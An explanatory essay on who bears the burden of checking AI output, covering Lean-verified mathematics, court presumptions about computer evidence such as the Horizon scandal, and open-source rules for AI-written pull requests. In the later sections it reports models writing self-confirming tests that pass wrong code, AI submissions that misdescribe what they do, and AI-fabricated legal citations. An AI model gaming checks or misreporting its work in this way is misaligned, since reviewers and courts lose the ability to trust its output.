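Preparation can reduce the work of checking. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and a computer with a good set of tests can check a program without anybody reading the code. But somebody has to write the key or the tests, and that person's choices determine what the check covers. Alperen Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

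Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when the developer can grade many attempts quickly and accurately. If Wei is right, the outputs that are hardest to check tend to come from tasks on which models have had the poorest feedback. A model's success rate on Sudoku, where answers are easy to check, is therefore no reason to presume that its dietary advice is sound.

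### Paying once or paying many times

Ma points out that an author has to organise an argument only once, but every reader who checks it has to reconstruct it separately. Suppose 50 readers each need three hours to work out what a paper's claims rest on. If the author spent ten hours on a clear map of the argument and this cut each reader's time to two hours, readers would save 50 hours in total. If only five people ever checked the paper, the map would take twice as much time as it saved. A duty to supply evidence therefore makes more sense for outputs that many people will rely on than for ones that hardly anyone will read.

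Ma proposes such a map, which he calls a blueprint. It lists a project's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and records which ones support or contradict which. Ma has built a prototype and says that outside mathematics it is meant to make claims easier to inspect, not to prove them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose recording which parts of an AI system's reasoning a person has already checked, so that later users can build on that work.

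A model can also generate a blueprint, including a tidy one for a bad argument. Authors can now produce required extra documents as easily as the paper itself, so the effort involved no longer keeps out careless work. The requirement is useful only if mistakes are easier to spot in the blueprint than in the paper.

Ma doubts that better AI could fix the problem by itself, partly because paper mills can keep using less reliable models. Better generators also let one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine each one. This seems right about volume, but it leaves open how little work each examination could take. In mathematics, checking now takes much less work than it used to.

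### When submissions outgrow reviewers

Even if each check is affordable, there may be too many of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes V for the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L for the reviewer time each one takes, and C for the reviewer time available. (L here has nothing to do with the loss from a wrong output.) Reviewers can examine everything properly only if

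V × L ≤ C

Once the load exceeds their capacity C, checkers must skip some outputs or rush. Naito cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

More accurate AI may not reduce the number of wrong outputs that reviewers approve. If p is now the share of V outputs that contain an error, and reviewers catch a share d of those, they approve Vp(1 − d) wrong outputs. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 outputs, 10 percent are wrong, and they catch 80 percent of the wrong ones. They approve 20 wrong outputs. If a better model halves the error rate but people submit three times as many outputs, reviewers who still catch 80 percent of the wrong ones will approve 30.

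Reviewers may no longer catch 80 percent of the errors. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. If the catch rate fell to 70 percent, 45 wrong outputs would get through. If the reviewers had time for only 1,000 of the 3,000 outputs, what happened to the other 2,000 would depend on the default. Assuming reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors in the outputs they checked, accepting the rest unread would let through 110 wrong outputs in all. Rejecting the rest would let through only 10 but turn away 1,900 sound ones.

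More failures don't always mean a worse result. In the example where failures rise from 20 to 30, sound outputs also rise, from 900 to 2,850. If a sound output brings in 100 and a wrong one costs 1,000, the gain before paying reviewers grows from 70,000 to 255,000. Naito's argument is about fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where he thinks errors can do severe or irreversible harm and the absolute number of serious failures should set the limit. His argument is more convincing where the people harmed by the errors get little of the benefit.

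Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95 percent delays it by 11.4 years. A limit on submissions can slow the growth. According to Naito, the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026. He proposes estimating the load from features that anyone can count, such as pages and references, and capping how much enters review. In his simulations, this delays overload by a median of three years more than strengthening review alone. But he assumed the parameter ranges instead of measuring them, and no real field's submissions can grow at a compound rate forever.

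A cap on submissions rations review time, but it excludes good work along with bad and doesn't settle what to presume about the submissions it allows. Open-source maintainers face the same shortage of review time. Naito leaves out fields where a machine can check correctness, and many submissions may be much easier to handle in those fields.

### Mathematics as a test case

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Even at two working days per manuscript,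 one expert would need about six years to check them all.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One error was enough to refute three papers, but nobody could have verified the other 719 in a day by reading them.

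About 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof checker, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. These figures come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean.

In a formal proof, a computer has checked every step down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Until recently, people had to translate ordinary proofs into this form by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

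In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can formalise their own results. Whoever submits an AI-generated proof can therefore often supply a formal version at modest cost, and readers can reasonably ask for one before they spend days checking the argument.

The same kind of evidence is possible for software. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof avoids the 10^22 years of testing.

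### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that this statement is the one the author advertised. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero gives a counterexample. The statement is therefore false, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed.

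That mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too *easy* is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about an earlier set of OpenAI results, describes the outcome as a theorem that is true but off target. The post also warns about "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof in Lean. If one lemma contains it, everything built on that lemma is unproved. A search can find a "sorry", but only someone who understands the mathematics can tell whether a statement is off target.

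Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the word "Lean" and assumed the conjecture had been formally proved would be giving the proof a presumption of correctness that the code does not support.

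Checking a statement can itself be hard work, because its meaning depends on the definitions behind it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents 43.1 million lines of formal proof for a theorem whose original proof spans thousands of journal pages. According to Xena, about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter for the statement, so Lean leaves a person roughly one line in 7,700 to read. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

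He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is partly reasonable, since leaving out or garbling one of the groups would probably make the classification false and so unprovable. But a proof might not expose a definition that was too loose.

Somebody also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Having the proponent supply the hardware and an outsider run the check is a sensible way to divide the burden.

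The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in number theory. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a bug in its kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers issued a fix an hour after the report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a separate checker did not share the bug, though Kumar had found a different one in it. Running two independent checkers therefore makes a false acceptance less likely, but someone determined to fool both may succeed. An honest author has no reason to search for such bugs, and should worry much less about them than about a mistake in the statement being proved.

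People also disagree about how fast to formalize mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Future proofs will build on its definitions, so leaving a library unchecked could save work only temporarily.

### The Yang–Mills review

In autumn 2026, OpenAI approached a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, with an AI-generated proof about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The committee had neither expected nor asked for the proof, which was meant to establish that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*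 that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether its formal and informal versions agreed.

The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

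OpenAI had supplied about as much evidence as a proponent can, but the committee still had to do the hardest part of the review. If physicists had accepted any theorem that Lean accepts, they would have relied on a statement that did not yet support the announcement. Rejecting the claim at the first shortfall would have meant turning away a correct proof. Asking the proponent to fix the statement would have been a fairer use of the reviewers' time, but outsiders would still have had to judge the new version.

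The committee at first withheld the proof while checking it. On November 25 it said that a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, but that the physics community should decide the policy rather than the group that applies it. That day it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, and it will release anything further as it arrives until the community has discussed the policy. It has also offered to look at other researchers' work on the theory, but can't promise to review every submission.

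## Who holds the evidence: how courts treat disputed machine output

OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills committee its proof and the material needed to check it. But people who dispute a machine's output in court often face an opponent who holds the evidence and is reluctant to share it. Students who dispute a computer's mark and outsiders who doubt a developer's unpublished safety tests can have the same problem.

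Putting the burden of proof on whoever has access to the evidence saves time, because the operator of a system can look up a log entry that an outsider might spend months trying to reconstruct. It also lets a court learn something when an operator produces no records. Suppose 90 percent of disputed systems were working properly. When a court asks for records, operators of working systems produce them 95 percent of the time, and operators of faulty ones 20 percent of the time. If an operator produces nothing, the chance that its system was working falls from 90 percent to 36 percent.

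But honest operators may also have reasons to refuse to disclose their records. If half the operators of working systems withhold them to protect trade secrets, there is still an 85 percent chance that the system of an operator who refuses was working. A court should offer a safe way to disclose records before it draws conclusions from a refusal.

### From section 69 to Horizon

English criminal law once placed this burden on the party relying on the computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless that party showed that:

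- there were no reasonable grounds to believe that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate; and
- the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section did little about common sources of error, such as people entering the wrong data, and that compliance was getting harder as computer systems grew more complex. Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

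Courts already presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the barrister Stephen Mason (2025) argues that the Law Commission was wrong to reason from breath-alcohol testers. A breath tester measures one thing, and a technician can test it against a sample of known strength, but nobody can test a national accounting network so simply.

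Horizon was such a network, supplied by Fujitsu to the Post Office, whose local branches are mostly run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branch accounts, and the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, treated the shortfalls as evidence of crime. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) reports more than 700 resulting prosecutions for offences such as theft and false accounting.

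Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024, but the authorities are still looking into others. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing those cases.

### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

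In theory, the presumption was easy to rebut. According to Mason, a defendant only had to cast some doubt on the system's reliability, and the prosecution then had to prove that the system was working. The defendant therefore had a burden of production on this point, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the prosecution.

But sub-postmasters could not easily find evidence that cast doubt on Horizon. They could see only a shortfall at their branches, which looked the same whether the software had lost a transaction or somebody had taken the money. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors, but sub-postmasters had no access to it.

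Defendants could ask the court to order disclosure. Mason says that judges often confuse the presumption with the rules on disclosure, and refuse requests on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. A defendant could therefore need evidence of a fault before getting the records needed to find it. Many lawyers didn't know what to ask for, and defendants struggled to pay for experts who did. A presumption that nobody can rebut also appears to be confirmed, because the system's faults never come out in court.

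People disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. Mason reports the lawyer Graham Smith's point that, outside road traffic cases, there is little or no case law in which a party explicitly relied on it. Mason replies that scarce case law does not prove that nobody invoked the presumption, and argues that the prosecuting barrister used it against Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress jailed for theft in 2010. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence.

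If the government is right, section 69 might not have saved the defendants. It could be easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how a shop's tills worked could give the necessary evidence about them, without a computer expert. The Post Office could presumably have found a witness to vouch for Horizon.

Another option is to keep the presumption but make it a crime to withhold evidence gathered for a prosecution. This would deter concealment, but it wouldn't make prosecutors ask for the error log, and the presumption gives them little reason to ask. The presumption therefore probably contributed to the convictions even where nobody mentioned it in court.

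### What a new English rule might cover

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence *generated* by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captured or recorded:

| Inside the proposed scope | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Texts, emails and social media posts |
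| Automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports from records entered into devices, such as hospital handhelds | Breathalyser readouts and mobile phone extraction reports |

The ministry is worried about the volume of computer evidence. If Parliament simply restored section 69, the rule could apply to every text message in a fraud or rape case, and large numbers of driving cases also depend on computer evidence. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports the ministry's warning that making prosecutors prove that software works could affect how quickly cases are prosecuted.

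Mason objects that distinguishing generated from recorded evidence does not separate doubtful evidence from reliable evidence. The forensic tools that extract data from phones have bugs too. A better reason to exempt most text messages is that the sender and the recipient each have a copy, so both sides can usually check them. A defendant who disputes Horizon's records has no separate copy to compare them with.

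Mason proposes that the parties first agree which computer evidence they don't dispute. The court would then order technical disclosure and expert evaluation only for the rest. This would spare prosecutors from certifying thousands of emails that nobody questions, though a defendant could still cause delay by disputing everything. He also wants a code of practice based on proposals he made with eight other experts. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) records that the group sent these proposals to the ministry in November 2020, more than four years before the ministry consulted the public.

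Proof that an AI system was "operating properly" may not help a court decide whether its output is correct. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the later presumption outdated, because police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face recognition system can work exactly as its designers intended and still pick out the wrong person. A section 69 certificate for that system would be accurate but almost useless to the court, which would need to know how often the system makes mistakes with similar images and similar people.

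In September 2026 the ministry's page still promised a summary of the responses "in due course".

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable. The rule clearly covers an expert who uses AI, but it may not cover AI output presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button".

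In August 2025, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

Many commenters found these terms too broad or too vague, so the committee's preferred redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it:

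1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Ordinarily, that party would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anybody has validated the system in similar circumstances, and what records it keeps. It also suggests they consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences. A vendor that let no outsider test its product would therefore make its customers' evidence harder to admit.

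If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But the note allows an expert to establish reliability by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This seems sensible, because a good record on similar cases is often better evidence than a plausible explanation of one result.

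However, the redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accounting program that adds up transactions probably isn't one, so the redraft would not cover a system like Horizon.

### Objections and the May 2026 decision

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

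Some opponents of Rule 707 thought the problem it addressed was imaginary. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes testimony that nobody was likely to risk presenting such technical evidence without an expert. The Justice Department said that the problem had yet to appear in court and that it would rather have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, answered that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence. Both may be describing their own experience accurately, since prosecutors have little reason to notice when an expert is missing if the rules don't require one.

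Others feared that the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the related claim that the rule would let parties present AI evidence without an expert, replying that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). At the May meeting she gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that can both extract and analyse a phone's contents. Under the current rules, a judge can admit its conclusion about someone's key contacts through a lay witness, with no Rule 702 scrutiny.

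A harder problem is how to test AI evidence after a judge has admitted it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises the question of whether the other side can do so at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The redraft requires an expert only to persuade the judge, so the jury might never hear from that person. The committee considered also requiring an expert at trial, but its members preferred the more flexible version.

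On May 7, 2026, the committee decided against advancing Rule 707 and chose to consult technologists and litigators in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

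### How much doubt should shift the burden

The committee also has a draft rule on deepfakes, which it is keeping in reserve. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. At present, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and a witness who recognises the people in it may be enough. Under the draft, if a challenger produced enough evidence to support a finding that the video was fake, the party offering it would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

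Committee members and officials disagreed about how hard the challenger's first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department wondered how anyone could take that step if AI fakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, suggested that circumstances such as the device a file came from could be enough. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, worried instead that a defendant might do so simply by swearing that he was not the person in the video.

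The Horizon cases also depended on how much evidence courts required before the Post Office had to prove that its system worked. Sub-postmasters could not produce an error log, but they could swear that they had taken no money and show that their own records didn't match Horizon's. If courts had accepted that as enough, the burden would have shifted to the Post Office. Guilty defendants can swear to the same things, so a low threshold brings more disputes, but it would have been fairer to people who had no other way to raise a doubt.

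### Disclosure first: the EU's product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 lets people seeking compensation for a defective product obtain evidence before they have to prove their case. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose. Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as hospital notes and the pump's dose history. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, so the manufacturer has one fewer innocent reason to withhold evidence. It can also require the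 manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. The manufacturer can request evidence from the patient too.

Article 10 supplies the presumptions. The court must presume that the pump was defective if any of these holds:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the pump breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.

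If the pump is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Even if the manufacturer hands over everything, the patient may still be unable to explain how the software chose the dose. Article 10 therefore also requires the court to presume a defect or causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut this presumption, as it may the others. How much the presumption helps the patient depends on how courts read "likely". It may add little where civil courts already ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, but it should matter more in countries with a stricter civil standard.

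Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline must rely on existing national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, so it does not help someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty AI decision.

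### Presuming that the AI malfunctioned

A proposal from American legal scholarship would help those people. Courts would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if it was advanced, opaque, and used to make consequential decisions about individuals, though the developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. If a rejected job applicant alleged that a hiring system disadvantaged one group, the vendor rather than the applicant would have to explain how the system ranked people, because the vendor is better placed to find out.

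Opacity is not evidence of a fault. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, even when the answer was right. If vendors could rebut the presumption only by explaining the output, it would be as hard to rebut as the one in favour of Horizon, and they would lose cases over sound decisions. They might then withdraw useful systems or choose simpler ones that are easier to explain but less accurate.

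Courts could soften this by accepting other kinds of rebuttal, as the note to draft Rule 707 does. A vendor could show low error rates for different groups of applicants and a record of the information the system used in the disputed case. Courts could also require some sign from the applicant that the decision was wrong before applying the presumption, much as the EU directive requires a plausible claim. With both changes the proposal looks workable, though it becomes more a duty to keep and produce records than a presumption of malfunction.

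### Lawyers who sign what AI has written

The judge, the opposing lawyer and the lawyer who signed a legal brief can all look up the court cases it cites, so none of them has better access to the evidence. Courts have made it the signer's duty to check the citations, which takes less work than leaving everyone else to do it.

In the early case of *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers for citing fictitious decisions generated by AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that a database of similar incidents now has more than 2,293 entries. The American Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 to verify AI output in proportion to the task and the tool. New York's court system has gone further with a model rule, available since June 2026, that individual judges may adopt. Under the rule, anyone who files AI-assisted material must review it carefully and independently ensure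 that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they have done so, and they risk sanctions if they haven't.

Other courts rely on their existing powers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, federal judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that her court in Alexandria, Virginia, had no plans for standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

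Checking citations catches only some errors. If an AI-written brief omits a precedent that decides the case, a reader cannot tell from the brief alone. Williams points out that finding the omission requires redoing the research the tool was supposed to do. Under the New York rule, people are also expected to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations", but there is little evidence about these. Studies have found that commercial legal research tools give incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries, but they do not measure how serious the errors are or how easily a reader would spot them.

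Williams argues that the duty to evaluate these tools has fallen on the people least able to do it. Under New York's guidance, legal aid programmes should track their own error rates. When a judge adopts the model rule, it also binds people without lawyers, whose only available help may be a chatbot.

Dividing the burden would make more sense. Whoever signs a document can reasonably answer for each citation in it, while vendors supply error rates for their tools and let outsiders check them. A small legal aid office that reviews 50 AI-assisted filings and finds no missing precedents can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is just under 6 percent or lower. A vendor can run the same test on thousands of filings and share the results with every customer.

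## Code contributions and bug reports

A lawyer who signs an AI-written brief is responsible for the cases it cites. Many open-source software projects now want people who submit AI-written code to take the same responsibility for it. Anyone can use and adapt these projects' code. The projects rely on outsiders for many fixes but don't let them change the official version directly.

### How a pull request works

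An outsider copies the project's code, changes the copy, and submits a *pull request*, a request for the maintainers, who run the project, to merge the change into the official version. Automated tests usually run first, a step known as continuous integration. A maintainer then reads the change, works out its purpose and what it might break, and often asks for an explanation, more tests or a revision. The maintainer then merges the request or closes it. If nobody does either, the official code stays as it was.

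The formal rule for outside code was "reject unless verified" long before AI, yet maintainers accepted most pull requests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites earlier research on 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects, of which maintainers merged about 85 percent. Reviewers could usually assume that the author had done part of the verification, because someone who had spent a weekend on a fix had probably run it and could explain why it worked.

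The default burden of proof is the same as before, but AI has shifted verification work from authors to maintainers. A person can now submit a tidy patch, with tests and a fluent description, without having run or even read it. The maintainer is then the first person to examine the code. The Metasploit project described some AI-assisted submissions as "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did".

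### What reviewers ask for

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, of whom 78 percent had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They asked how likely each person would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

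| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Most reviewers would still accept a routine AI-written cleanup without an explanation, so they did not reject AI authorship in itself. Hardly anyone would accept an unexplained patch to security-sensitive code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The gap between human and AI authors is largest for reorganised code. An author who reorganises a payment function, for example, claims that it still gives the same result for every possible input, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Reviewers seem to trust a human author to have considered some of the inputs that the tests miss.

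The true effect of authorship is probably smaller than the gaps in the table. Rahman and colleagues treat those gaps as upper bounds because the question about AI always came second and was about accepting the change without additional *human* explanation.

Most respondents set conditions before they would start a detailed review of an AI-authored request. Two thirds wanted it to pass the tests first, 57 percent wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19 percent said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was. Respondents were most likely to postpone or skip requests with vague, generic descriptions (65 percent). About half put off very large changes that had not been split up, and about half put off behaviour changes without tests.

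Passing tests is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model that wrote the code may also have written the tests. Suppose a model writes a function to calculate sales tax, then writes a test that uses the function's own output as the expected answer. The test will pass even if the tax is wrong. One respondent complained that AI often writes tests like this. Others wanted evidence suited to the particular change instead, such as a rollback plan for a database migration or proof that a screen reader can use a redesigned page.

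Newcomers can meet most of these demands. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not come back, 56 percent wanted the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before review. Only 13 percent would close a submission that appeared to be unmodified AI output. While 82 percent of respondents gave heavy weight to a professional response to initial feedback, only 23 percent did so for an active GitHub profile. It is fairer to newcomers to make the burden of proof depend on their conduct in the current exchange than on their reputation.

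Rahman and colleagues argue that people can hardly respond well to feedback on a change they don't understand. This argument is less convincing when a submitter can paste the reviewer's questions into a model and post its replies. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool for checking code, already complain of "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance via the code review process". A good reply from a model may still answer the reviewer's question, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether anyone will be there to repair the code in six months.

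The survey records what people say they do. Rahman and colleagues had nearly 3,900 email addresses for possible respondents and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received 261 responses. Developers who are tired of AI submissions may have been more likely to reply.

### Bans, conditions and closed doors

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked at 1,000 of the most popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found written AI policies in 118. Sixty of these policies welcome AI-assisted contributions, 32 permit them and 26 discourage them. Of all 118, 60 require contributors to disclose their use of AI and 88 require a person to oversee the work.

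*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the written rules of 67 projects and communities as of February 2026. Fourteen mainly prohibit AI contributions, 40 allow them under conditions specific to AI, and 13 apply their ordinary quality rules whether or not the contributor used AI. Yang and colleagues picked projects that had explicit rules, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each approach is in open source generally.

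Some projects ban AI-generated code because of doubts that a code review cannot resolve. The emulator QEMU declines it because its copyright status is unsettled, and checking that code works doesn't establish who owns it. Under the rules of the operating system NetBSD, code from a language model "is presumed to be tainted", and nobody may add it without prior written approval from the project's core team.

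Other bans are meant to save time. Immich, a program for storing photos, asks people not to open pull requests generated with a language model because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. This reason depends on how often generated code causes that extra work, so it could stop applying as models improve. Better code wouldn't remove the reason for a copyright ban, because even flawless code can have doubtful origins.

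Bans are also hard to enforce. Raskin and colleagues studied requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop. Only 13.9 percent of authors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked. A project that bans AI code must therefore guess which contributions contain it, and it will catch honest contributors more easily than dishonest ones. Requiring disclosure has a milder version of the same problem if reviewers treat disclosed work more harshly. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, tries to avoid this by promising not to penalize contributors for using AI tools.

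Some software projects require contributors to support their submissions with evidence. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of computers, says it aims to shift "the burden of proof back to the contributor". Its contributors may not answer a reviewer's question by saying that the AI wrote the code. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in the logs of their own test runs whenever they change what the code does. PyTorch, a machine learning library, wants each proposed change to address an issue that the project has already agreed to act on, so that reviewers don't have to decide whether the change should be made at all. Half of the 40 projects with AI-specific conditions require this general kind of evidence, as do about three in ten of those that rely on ordinary quality rules.

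Evidence that a maintainer can rerun is much more useful than evidence they have to take on trust. A model can invent a test log in seconds. It can also write a fake test, but the maintainer can run that test on the old and new code and see whether the result changes.

The 13 projects with ordinary quality rules put similar burdens on everyone. At curl, contributors must ensure that they have the right to submit their code, whether they wrote it by hand or generated it. Maintainers therefore don't have to guess who used AI, but careful human authors do extra paperwork because of other people's carelessness.

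A few projects have stopped considering outside code. The project behind tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically closes all pull requests from outsiders, and says this is temporary until GitHub offers better tools for managing them. The Zig programming language project, which strictly bans AI, moved its main site from GitHub to a rival, Codeberg, and expected fewer violations there because GitHub heavily promotes AI features. GitHub now lets projects turn pull requests off or limit how many each outsider can have open.

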